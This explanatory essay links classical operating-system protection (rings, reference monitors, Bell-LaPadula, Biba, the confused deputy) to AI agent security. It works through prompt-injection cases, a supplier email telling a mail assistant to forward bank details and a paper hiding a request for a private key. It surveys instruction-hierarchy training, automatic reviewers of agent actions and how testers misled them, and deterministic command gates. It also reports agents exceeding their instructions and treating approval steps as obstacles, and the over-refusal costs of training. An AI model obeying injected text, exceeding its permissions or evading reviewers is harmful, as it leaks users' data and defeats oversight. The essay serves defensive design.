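# Protection layers, access checks and trusted components in the security architecture of AI systems

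## Rings, reference monitors and the trusted computing base

Any computer that runs programs from more than one source needs a way to decide which programs may read, change or execute what. Since the 1960s, operating systems have done this by ranking code by privilege, checking every access to a resource against a rule, and limiting the size of the part of the system that the rest depends on. People who build products around language models now borrow these three ideas. A language model is a program, trained on a lot of text, that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Many products let the model search a mailbox, run code or edit files for its user. People disagree about how well the borrowed ideas fit, and following the dispute requires knowing the originals in some detail, because they came with conditions that are easy to forget.

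### Protection rings

Multics was a time-sharing system that MIT developed with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Laboratories. Its users had different goals and answered to different authorities, but they wanted to share programs and data. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) described a processor that would let them share them. In one of the paper's motivating cases, user A lets user B consult a sensitive file, but only through a program of A's that records each request. B's computation must therefore gain a right when it enters A's program and lose it when it leaves. A protection domain is a set of access rights under which a piece of code runs, and this case requires two domains within one computation.

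In the most general design, a computation could have any number of domains, related in any way. Schroeder and Saltzer considered building this cheaply and simply a difficult research problem, so Multics had eight strictly ordered domains, the protection rings 0 to 7. Each ring had all the rights of every higher-numbered ring. The lowest-level supervisor code ran in ring 0 and the rest of the supervisor in ring 1. Ordinary user programs ran in ring 4, which left rings 2 and 3 free for subsystems like A's. A user could put a half-debugged or borrowed program in ring 5, where it could reach only what the user had exposed to it. Programs in rings 6 and 7 could not call the supervisor, and Schroeder and Saltzer suggest using ring 6 for student programs being tested by a grading program in ring 4.

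Multics divided memory into segments, each with a descriptor that the processor consulted on every reference to find the segment's location. The ring check used the same lookup, so it added very little overhead. The descriptor held on/off flags for reading, writing and executing, and three numbers, R1 ≤ R2 ≤ R3, that defined the segment's ring brackets. Code in rings 0 to R1 could write the segment, code in rings 0 to R2 could read it, and code in rings R1 to R2 could execute it. Code in rings R2 + 1 to R3 could only call the segment, and only at a gate, one of a fixed number of permitted entry points. A successful call moved execution inward to ring R2. Without gates, a program could have jumped into the middle of privileged code and skipped any checks at its beginning.

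A keeps the salaries and the audit log in separate data segments, each with reading and writing enabled and R1 = R2 = R3 = 3. A's auditing program is a segment with execution enabled, R1 = R2 = 3, R3 = 5, and gates at locations 0 and 1. B is on the access lists of all three segments and runs an ordinary program in ring 4.

| Reference | Ring that counts | Rings allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
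| B's program reads the salaries directly | 4 | 0 to 3 | Refused |
| B's program calls the auditing program at location 1 | 4 | 4 to 5, at a gate | Allowed; execution moves to ring 3 |
| The auditing program reads the salaries | 3 | 0 to 3 | Allowed |
| The auditing program writes its answer to an address from B, which points into the audit log | 4 | 0 to 3 | Refused |

In the last row, the auditing program runs in ring 3 and may write to its own log at any time, but the address came from B. The processor stores a ring number with every address a program passes along, and it checks the reference against the larger of that number and the current ring. In effect, the hardware allows only what the least privileged code that could have influenced the address may do, so B cannot trick A's program into damaging A's log. The protection holds as long as A's program does not deliberately lower the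 number.

Few systems kept eight rings. On the first Multics machine every crossing trapped into the supervisor, so the designers began with two supervisor rings and one user ring, then merged the two supervisor rings for a time while they tuned the crossing software. The new processor removed most of that overhead, but there were other reasons to use only two rings. An operating system that has to run on many makes of processor can rely only on the modes they all share, in practice a privileged mode and an unprivileged one. Intel's x86 processors have offered four rings since the 1980s, but their page tables, which modern systems rely on for memory protection, distinguish only user pages from supervisor pages. Rings also cannot protect two programs that distrust each other, as Schroeder and Saltzer concede, because one of them must run in the more privileged ring. Systems came to put such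 programs in separate processes with separate memory, and a kernel mode and a user mode are enough for the remaining protection.

The inner ring grows larger than necessary when it includes code that doesn't need protection. Schroeder and Saltzer give an example from Multics, where only two functions of the package that ran the typewriter terminals needed protection: copying data through shared buffers and starting the device. The designers put the whole package in the innermost ring because they assumed that calls into the supervisor were slow.

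### The reference monitor and what it rests on

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered how large the privileged part of a system can be before nobody can vouch for it. The study was written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run arbitrary programs. Defenses that keep outsiders off the machine do not stop such a user.

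The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of authorised kinds of reference. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (a file, a device, another program), and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism. First, it must be tamper-proof. Second, the system must always invoke it, and if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. Third, it must be small enough that analysts can ensure their analysis and testing are complete, because otherwise there is no basis for certification.

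These conditions are severe, and Anderson shows how one product failed them. GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, relied on a hardware register that confined each user program to its own memory. But the supervisor performed input and output for users, and most of it ran with that confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke its check. The supervisor could not serve as the reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. It was also open to tampering, as several successful penetration exercises had already shown.

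Anderson was equally sceptical about testing by attack. "Tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system, can find flaws, and all the known teams had so far succeeded. But the panel held that if a team found none, the only proper conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown. The panel also doubted that anyone could add security to a finished system with local patches.

The trusted computing base (TCB), a term that came into general use later, is the set of all components whose failure could break the system's security policy, meaning the rules on which actions and information flows are allowed. A component is "trusted" in this sense if security depends on it, whatever its quality. A sloppy device driver that runs in kernel mode therefore belongs to the TCB, because its failure could break the policy. The TCB also includes the reference monitor and everything the monitor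 depends on. Anderson's study lists several such dependencies that the reference monitor concept does not itself address: correct identification of users, physical security, protected communication lines, and working hardware.

### Design principles

Three years after their Multics paper, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight general principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They offered them as warnings rather than absolute rules, because no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. Four of the principles recur throughout the argument about AI agents.

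Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the rights the job needs. This limits the damage from an error and shortens the list of programs to audit when someone misuses a right. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to a protected object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also be wary of storing the result of a check to save time, since the authority behind it may later change.

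Fail-safe defaults mean that a system should refuse any action that no rule permits, because a designer's omissions are then easier to notice. If a legitimate action is missing from a list of permissions, a user soon complains, whereas a dangerous action missing from a list of prohibitions goes unnoticed because the system still works in ordinary use. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception is enough to gain access.

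Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Simplicity and complete mediation correspond to two of Anderson's three requirements, that the monitor be small and that the system always invoke it. Perhaps least privilege fared better because an administrator can quickly remove an unneeded right from one account, whereas complete mediation depends on the design of the whole system.

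### Secrecy, integrity and the flow of information

An access check does not control what a program does with the information afterwards. A program allowed to read a secret file and write to a public one can copy the secret file's contents into the public file, and both accesses pass the check. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "confinement" for the problem of letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that it cannot release that data.

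David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the MITRE Corporation in the early 1970s, gave the standard rule for secrecy. Assign a level L to every subject s and every object o, with higher numbers for more secret material. Then:

- s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o);
- s may write o only if L(s) ≤ L(o).

The short form is "no read up, no write down". The second inequality, which bans writing down, is needed because the subject is a program. A cleared officer may be trustworthy, but the officer's software may contain a hidden function that copies secrets into a public file. The ban blocks that copy even if the software was designed to make it.

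Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, turned the inequalities round in order to protect integrity. With I for the trustworthiness of a subject or object:

- s may read o only if I(s) ≤ I(o);
- s may write o only if I(s) ≥ I(o).

A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or alter data more trustworthy than itself. Biba also described a less strict version, in which a program may read anything, but its integrity level then drops to min(I(s), I(o)), the lower of its own level and the data's. This is similar to the Multics rule for addresses, since in both cases an action is trusted only as much as the least trustworthy thing that could have influenced it.

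### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A system can store Anderson's access matrix by column or by row. Most operating systems store each column with its object, as a list of who may use it. A system can instead give each subject its own row, as a set of capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket which proves that whoever presents it may use the object it names. According to an introduction to capabilities on the blog Habitat Chronicles (2017), the idea probably goes back to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

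In *The Confused Deputy*, a short article from 1988, Hardy uses a story he describes as nearly true to explain why the difference is more than bookkeeping. At Tymshare, a time-sharing company, a compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and the operating system gave it a licence to write any file in SYSX so that it could write its statistics file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had a licence for that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing information.

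Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse output files in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler each time a new one appeared. Tymshare did add a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and its user's, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and resources other than files also needed protection. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

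Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. The user supplied only a file name, and the compiler used its licence to overwrite that file. A capability combines the name of a file with the authority to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would hand over one for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over. The Multics hardware had achieved something similar for memory addresses by keeping a ring number with each one, but file names in Hardy's system had no such record attached.

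Hardy was a senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS. He claims that capability-based systems were usually smaller than their rivals, but he bases this on his own experience and gives no figures. His diagnosis does not depend on this claim. He also warns that some systems that added capabilities to an existing design got more of the disadvantages of both approaches than of the advantages.

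### Agents as deputies

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as an AI model that works on a user's behalf by calling tools in a loop. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles an input from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model then produces text, which may take the form of a tool call, a structured request such as a search of the user's mail. If it does, the harness carries out the request with the user's credentials, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model produces an answer instead of a tool call.

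The model can affect the outside world only through the harness, which makes the harness a good place for a reference monitor. Separating trusted from untrusted input is harder, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email reach the model as one long sequence. The harness can label the parts, but the labels are also input, and the model's training determines how much they affect its behavior.

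Prompt injection exploits this. It is text in material the model reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the underlying behaviour is often wanted. An agent has to read a tool's documentation and act on it, and an agent asked to summarise a bug report may find that the report depends on another and sensibly summarise both. In their view, helpful adjustment differs from harmful injection in the text's provenance (the record of where it came from) and in how far the change departs from the original task. They compare the situation to a web browser, which loads scripts from many sites but generally knows which site each script came from and confines it accordingly. They argue that current agents have no dependable way to do either. In most of the eleven real attacks on agents they review, secure information flow is among the principles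 violated.

An assistant might have access to an office worker's mailbox through a harness that offers tools for searching, reading and sending mail. The worker asks it to summarise this week's emails from suppliers and send the summary to a colleague. One otherwise ordinary supplier email contains an instruction to forward the company's bank details to an outside address. If the model treats that instruction as part of its task, it will produce tool calls to find the details and send them, and the harness will carry out both.

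The assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It is a deputy with the worker's rights to read the mailbox and send mail, and it reads text from someone who has neither right. Nobody has broken in, and an access check allows the message because the worker may send mail to that address. A programmer could have fixed the compiler by making it present a capability at the identifiable places in its code where its two authorities met. The assistant is harder to fix in this respect because its authorities meet inside the model, where there is no line of code to rewrite.

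The classical remedies still apply, but each has a drawback. Under the Multics rule for addresses, or Biba's less strict rule, everything the assistant does after reading the supplier's email carries only the supplier's authority. This blocks the forwarding, but it also blocks the summary, because the supplier has no right to send mail from the worker's account. Biba's strict rule would forbid the assistant to read the email at all. Bell and LaPadula's rule works better here. If the bank details are labelled confidential and the outside address public, the rule blocks the forwarding but still allows mail to a cleared colleague. However, someone has to assign the labels, and the same rule will block an email giving a supplier the company's account number even when the worker wants to send it.

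Capabilities fit this task best. The assistant could receive one capability to read the supplier emails and another to send a single message to the colleague, so no instruction in any email could make it write to anyone else. The hostile text can still shape what the colleague reads. A summary with a false account number, sent to the right person, may cost the company as much as the forwarding would have. The capabilities also have to match the task, and Christodorescu and colleagues stress that nobody knows an agent's task until the user types it.

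Some component must therefore distinguish the forwarding from the summary, and that component becomes part of the trusted computing base. Some people would include the model itself, after training it to prioritize its user's instructions over a supplier's. Others consider the model inherently untrustworthy and want fixed rules in the software that handles its tool calls, or a sealed environment around the whole agent that keeps the bank details out of reach. Others worry about the underlying machine and favor processors that can protect a program even from the computer's own operator.

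## The case for training the model to rank its instructions

An assistant that reads supplier emails has to act on some of the text in them and ignore the rest. A supplier may ask the reader to quote an order number, use a new delivery address or open an attachment, and whether the assistant should comply depends on what the worker using it wanted. People who favor training the model think such cases vary too much to list in advance. The model already has to interpret the worker's request, so they think it should also learn whose instructions take priority when two conflict.

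OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions. Its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) attributes the success of requests for forbidden content, attempts to extract private information and prompt injections to one root cause, the model following the wrong instruction. If that is right, learning to rank instructions would help against all three, whereas a rule about outgoing mail helps only with mail.

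### From three levels to four

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares the language models of its time to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, so that a stranger's text carries as much authority as the developer's. It proposes training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority. The system message, which holds the application developer's standing instructions, outranks the user's messages, and those outrank tool outputs such as web pages and emails. In one example, which closely resembles the supplier's email, a user asks an assistant to read the latest message, and the message contains a command to forward the whole inbox.

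A model that never obeyed text from a lower level would resist every such command, but it would also ignore many reasonable requests. Wallace and colleagues therefore distinguish aligned instructions, which fit the goals of the higher levels, from misaligned ones. A chatbot told to sell cars should comply when a customer asks it to speak Spanish, but should ignore a demand to sell a car for one dollar. Requests unrelated to the chatbot's job, such as a question about fluid dynamics, also count as misaligned.

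To teach compliance, they took a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it across the levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at the highest level. To teach resistance, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level text. For web pages and tool results, they simplified the task by treating every instruction as misaligned.

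Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy trained similarly without them. Resistance to attacks improved on every main test, by as much as 63%. It also improved on kinds of attack that the training examples left out, including jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety training, by up to 34%. Describing the hierarchy in the system message without this training worked much less well. However, the new model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to keep succeeding.

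OpenAI has since added a level, and the order is now system, developer, user, tool. The system message comes from the company that provides the model, and the developer message from whoever builds a product on it.

### The rule, applied to the supplier's email

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the four-level order as a procedure. Let B_0 be the set of all possible responses. Let C_i be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from system (1) to tool (4). Then:

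- B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i, if the two sets have at least one response in common;
- B_i = B_(i−1), if they have none.

Each role can narrow the set of responses that the roles above it allow. If a role's instructions would rule out every response in that set, the model ignores them.

In the supplier-email example, suppose that the system and developer messages permit all four of the responses below.

| Response | Satisfies the worker's request, read literally | Satisfies the request, read as "and send nothing else" | Satisfies the supplier's email |
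|---|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to the colleague | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send the summary and forward the bank details | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forward the bank details only | No | No | Yes |
| Send nothing | No | No | No |

Read literally, the worker's request allows the first two responses. One of them also satisfies the supplier's email, so the rule requires the assistant to forward the bank details. If the worker's request implies that nothing else should be sent, it allows only the first response. That response doesn't satisfy the supplier's email, so the assistant ignores the email.

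The formula therefore gives the right answer only after someone has worked out what the worker's request excludes, and workers rarely spell that out. Proponents of training want the model to learn this step from examples. Wallace and colleagues avoided the step by discarding every instruction in a tool result, but an assistant trained this way would also ignore a supplier's reasonable request to quote an order number. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, the assistant would include the order number, because a summary that includes it is still what the worker asked for.

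### How IH-Challenge trains the ranking

IH-Challenge is a set of tasks for reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and trains the model to produce more like those that score well. OpenAI lists three ways this training can go wrong when it deals with conflicting instructions, and the design of the tasks addresses each one.

A model may rank its instructions correctly and still fail a test because the task is hard. Guo and colleagues therefore use trivial tasks, such as including the word "kiwi", producing valid JSON (a standard data format) or keeping a PIN secret. Each task comes with a short Python program that checks the response against the higher-priority instruction, because conflicts can be subtle and a model acting as judge makes mistakes that the model in training can learn to exploit. A model could otherwise score well by refusing everything, so some tasks contain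 harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the higher-priority message describes as not confidential. Refusing these requests counts as a failure.

A language model drafts each task, a Python program to check responses, and a few sample responses that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues discard any task whose program doesn't separate the passing samples from the failing ones, and review the rest by hand. The lower-priority message stays blank until training begins, when a separate attacker model with no safety training writes one. The attacker is told whether its message made the model in training break the higher-priority instruction, and revises the message until it chooses to stop or reaches a fixed number of tries. The model in training answers the final version several times, the program scores the answers, and training then makes the passing ones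 more likely. The attacker never changes, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them against a model that keeps improving. Guo and colleagues also mix in ordinary tasks such as writing, so that the model does not lose other skills.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, followed the higher-priority instruction in an average of 94.1% of conflicts across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, even though the training tasks didn't involve dangerous content. This drop is the best evidence for OpenAI's claim about a single root cause. On an internal set of prompt injections against agents, the model resisted 100% of attacks, up from 44%. However, that set was fixed in advance, and human red-teamers who could revise their attacks still succeeded on some of the tasks.

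Training raised robustness in conflicts between developer and user messages from 83% to 95%, but robustness in conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. Science and mathematics scores held steady. On typical chat questions, the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. These losses are small, but they affect ordinary conversations, most of which involve no attack.

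When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalise refusal, average robustness rose further, to 95.7%, but helpfulness in conversations about sensitive subjects fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A robustness score on its own can therefore make a model look better when it has only become less useful.

### More levels, and heavier penalties at the top

Real products often have more than four sources of instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) uses five levels: the platform's governing policy (0), the developer's system prompt (1), settings for an individual user (2), the user's message (3), and data and tool outputs (4). The model has to get the priority right in each of the ten pairs these levels form.

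They compare this to the lattices of classical security, which order labels so that a system can decide which information flows to allow. An instruction hierarchy is such an ordering, and the ban on tool output overriding platform policy corresponds to Biba's rule against writing to more trustworthy data. The comparison works less well for the flow of information. Biba's strict rule stops a trusted program from reading less trustworthy data, whereas the model reads all five levels together and has to learn how much each should affect its answer.

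Bolliger and Jäger train with pairs of responses to the same conflict. One response correctly follows level i, and the other wrongly follows the less privileged level j. Standard preference training treats all such mistakes as equally bad. Their version minimises

−log σ(βΔr − δ(i, j)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. Δr measures how far this phase of training has raised the log-probability of the correct response relative to the wrong one. The term δ is a margin that training has to overcome, so a larger δ makes the model separate the two responses more sharply. In their preferred version, with k levels and a constant α,

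δ(i, j) = α(j − i)(k − 1 − i).

The margin grows with the distance between the levels and with the rank of the level that the wrong response overrides. With their α of 0.3, the margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 when a tool output overrides platform policy and 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 when it overrides only the user's message. A simpler version, δ = α(j − i), gives margins of 1.2 and 0.3 in the same two cases.

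They tested these on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request.

| Training | Conflicts resolved correctly | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 4.4% |
| Standard preferences | 81.4% | 12.0% |
| Margin by distance | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Margin by distance and rank | 83.8% | 5.7% |

The weighting halved over-refusals without a loss in accuracy. Each version was trained only once, so the 2.4-point gain over standard preferences could be chance. The best model resolved 97.5% of conflicts between the top and bottom levels but only 71.9% of those between neighbouring levels. In a product with many levels, legitimate instructions are most likely to conflict between neighbouring ones. Bolliger and Jäger tested only text answers and excluded agents that act, so their results do not show how an agent would handle the supplier's email.

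### Automatic permission review

A second model can also apply learned judgement to the first model's tool calls. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex created a demand for this. They edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine, and programmers asked to approve each risky step soon start doing so out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is wide, although the testers were not working on their own projects and may have taken less care than usual.

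Claude Code's auto mode puts each action through a fixed sequence, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow or deny particular actions or demand a prompt.
2. It approves actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder, apart from exceptions such as protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a second model, the classifier, which returns a verdict before the action runs.
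4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might use its prose to argue the classifier into a bad decision, and that hostile text usually enters through tool results.

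A reviewer of this kind could stop the mail assistant from forwarding the bank details, even though it never reads the supplier's email. The worker asked for a summary, and a tool call that sends bank details to an unknown address plainly does not match that request. The reviewer would be much less useful against a false account number in a summary sent to the right colleague, because it has no emails to compare the summary with. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in Claude Code, where the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up a job's identifier or made it up.

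To save time, the classifier first gives only a yes or no, erring towards blocking, and then reasons at length about the actions it has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, this second step cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. The full process still missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. As with the worker's request for a summary, it is hard to decide how far an instruction extends.

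OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex, describes an agent that works freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can read, change or contact. To act outside the sandbox, the agent must request approval from a reviewer, itself a Codex agent, which approves or denies that one action. The reviewer sees relevant tool results as well as the user's messages, which gives it more context than Anthropic's classifier but also exposes it to hostile text. Repeated denials end the agent's turn.

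In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that training pushes the main agent to finish its task, and so to treat an approval step as an obstacle. They therefore argue for a separate reviewer. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the reviewer received 720 and denied 7. On synthetic tests, it caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. Testers still found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect reviewers of this kind ever to provide deterministic guarantees.

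Both companies also keep fixed rules. Claude Code's classifier applies the limits a user states in conversation only while the message remains in the transcript, and Claude Code may drop old messages to save space. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells administrators to write a deny rule, which takes effect before the classifier and can't be overridden by any user.

### How a learned ranking differs from a hardware ring

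The Multics processor compared ring numbers before every memory reference and blocked any reference that failed the check, whatever the program contained. A language model makes no such comparison. Training changes the probabilities of its next words so that higher-priority text usually prevails, but this is never guaranteed, and how often it happens depends on the model and the wording. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested open models that received one formatting or language constraint from the system message and a contrary one from the user. The models followed the system message less than 18% of the time. The researchers then changed some of the numbers that a model stores as it reads its input, increasing those for the system's constraint and reducing those for the user's. Compliance with the system message rose to as much as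 92%.

The two mechanisms also have opposite defaults. A ring refuses any access that the segment's brackets do not grant, whereas the instruction hierarchy lets the model follow any lower-level instruction that does not conflict with a higher-level one. The hierarchy's default is why the literal reading of the worker's request allowed the forwarding. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults supports the ring's default.

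Rings also limit what code can reach, which ranking instructions does not do. When the supplier's email and the bank details are both in the model's input, the email can still influence a computation that includes the bank details, even if the model ranks the email lower. The ranking also relies on the harness to label each piece of text correctly, which *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats as a separate security requirement.

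A protection ring, however, could not distinguish the forwarding from the summary, because both use the same mail tool with the same worker's rights.

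## The case for fixed rules outside the model

A program that inspects each tool call has more information than a ring number provides. It can check which tool the model is calling, who would receive the message and, with some extra bookkeeping, where the message's contents came from. People who favor this approach want the model only to propose actions. A small deterministic program, which always gives the same answer to the same input, then decides which ones to carry out. The supplier's email may still mislead the model, but the model can then only propose a bad action.

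Advocates of fixed rules often cite an older bug, SQL injection. Programs used to paste a customer's input into a command written in SQL, the usual language for querying databases, so a customer who typed SQL could get the database to run it. Filters for suspicious input reduced the problem, but parameterised queries created a real boundary between command and input by sending them to the database separately. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection after this bug, wants a similar boundary for agents. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks is useless for security, because attackers will search for the 1% it misses.

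Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, offer a proof that training alone can never guarantee the separation of commands from data. They work at Los Alamos National Laboratory and have scientific agents in mind. Their guarantee covers only authorisation, meaning that the system never carries out an action or a transfer of information that the policy forbids. A user with permission to send email can still send a harmful message, and Bhattarai and Vu leave that problem to other defences.

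### The command gate

Bhattarai and Vu replace free-form tool calls with a finite action calculus, which they define as

F = (A, T, P, σ).

A is a finite set of action types, such as sending an email. T is a system of types for the parameters, which can require a recipient to be an email address. P is a set of predicates, conditions that are either true or false of a proposed action. The authorisation function σ gives the verdict:

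σ: A × T × Context → {allow, deny}.

The context contains facts that the model doesn't supply, including the user's identity, the scope of the session, the labels on the data and the abilities of each tool. An action passes through three phases:

1. **Propose.** The model picks an action type from A and fills in its parameters.
2. **Decide.** A policy checker that contains no language model evaluates σ.
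3. **Execute.** If the verdict is "allow", a trusted adapter translates the action into a real tool call. The model never writes that call itself.

For the mail assistant, A could contain SearchMail(query), Summarise(messages) and SendMail(recipient, body), and P could contain the condition that the recipient is in the company directory. If the supplier's email leads the model to propose SendMail with an outside address and the bank details, the checker returns "deny" because the address isn't in the directory. If the email leads the model to propose changing the mailbox's forwarding settings instead, the parser rejects the proposal because A has no such action. The wording of the email doesn't affect either result, since σ does not take it as input.

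Bhattarai and Vu call the whole mechanism a command gate. They state as a theorem that if σ is correctly implemented, no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action outside A or one for which σ returns "deny". By "correctly implemented" they mean that σ is deterministic, that it contains no language model and that every action must pass through it.

The proof is easy because the conclusion nearly repeats the assumptions. If nothing runs without permission and σ refuses permission, nothing runs. The theorem is still useful because it shows that enforcement depends entirely on a short list of ordinary programs rather than on the model. These programs, which form the trusted computing base, are: the parser, the policy engine, the component that labels data and checks its flow, the tool adapters and the audit log. A fault in any of the first four could defeat the gate.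 For example, an adapter might turn an approved action into the wrong tool call, or the context might contain the wrong user's identity.

The theorem also holds for a bad policy. If the policy lets the worker write to anyone, σ returns "allow" when the worker forwards the bank details, and the details leave the company without violating the theorem.

One objection is that a finite list of actions is too restrictive. Bhattarai and Vu reply that a deployer can add any legitimate action to the list, as long as it doesn't allow unbounded, free-form execution. This answer suits a mail assistant better than a coding agent, whose most useful tool is often a command line that runs whatever the agent types. If "run this command" were added to A, σ would have to evaluate arbitrary programs. Bhattarai and Vu relate the problem of deciding in general whether an action is safe to the halting problem,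 which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this in every case. They therefore recommend conservative policies with an explicit procedure for exceptions.

Bhattarai and Vu also propose criteria for success. The gate should let through no forbidden calls on injection benchmarks, wrongly block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, reduce task success by less than 10% and typically decide in under 50 milliseconds. They report no measurements against these targets.

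### A permitted action can carry the wrong data

An assistant that answers suppliers must have permission to write to them. A hostile supplier could therefore obtain a competitor's prices through a permitted reply. A gate that checks only the tool and the recipient would let this reply through.

Bhattarai and Vu deal with this by labelling data as untrusted, internal or confidential, in ascending order, and making the labels available to σ. In their example, a research assistant opens a paper containing a hidden request for the user's private key, a file that proves the user's identity to other computers. The model proposes an email containing the key. The gate blocks the email because its body contains confidential material that was not first released by a Declassify action, which is an explicit, logged permission. Since "untrusted" is the lowest label, an outsider's text may flow into documents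 at every level, as under Bell and LaPadula's rule. The order therefore protects secrets but does not keep false information out of the company's records.

Accurate labels are hard to maintain when a single model reads everything. If the assistant opens the bank details and twenty supplier emails and then writes a summary, the gate cannot reliably trace which words came from which document. The cautious choice is to label the whole summary confidential, but then the worker's colleague may never receive it.

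Another of Bhattarai and Vu's example policies has the opposite weakness. If the most recent input is untrusted, σ denies any attempt to read confidential material unless the user confirms it. But if the agent opens a hostile email and then an internal memo, the memo becomes the most recent input even though the email is still in the text the model reads.

Bhattarai and Vu also split the agent into a planner and a worker. The planner has few privileges, reads untrusted documents and proposes actions. The worker has more privileges, carries out approved actions and receives only labelled extracts. Hostile text cannot trigger actions directly, but it still reaches the component that makes the plan. Willison proposed nearly the reverse in 2023.

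### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) keeps untrusted text away from whatever does the planning. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the two models, executes the actions and stores the results in variables. When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work together as follows:

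1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model, which knows only the variable's name, asks for a summary of $VAR1.
3. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model, and stores the answer as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show the user $VAR2.

The summary also has to stay out of the privileged model's input, because it may repeat the hostile instruction. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list before passing it on.

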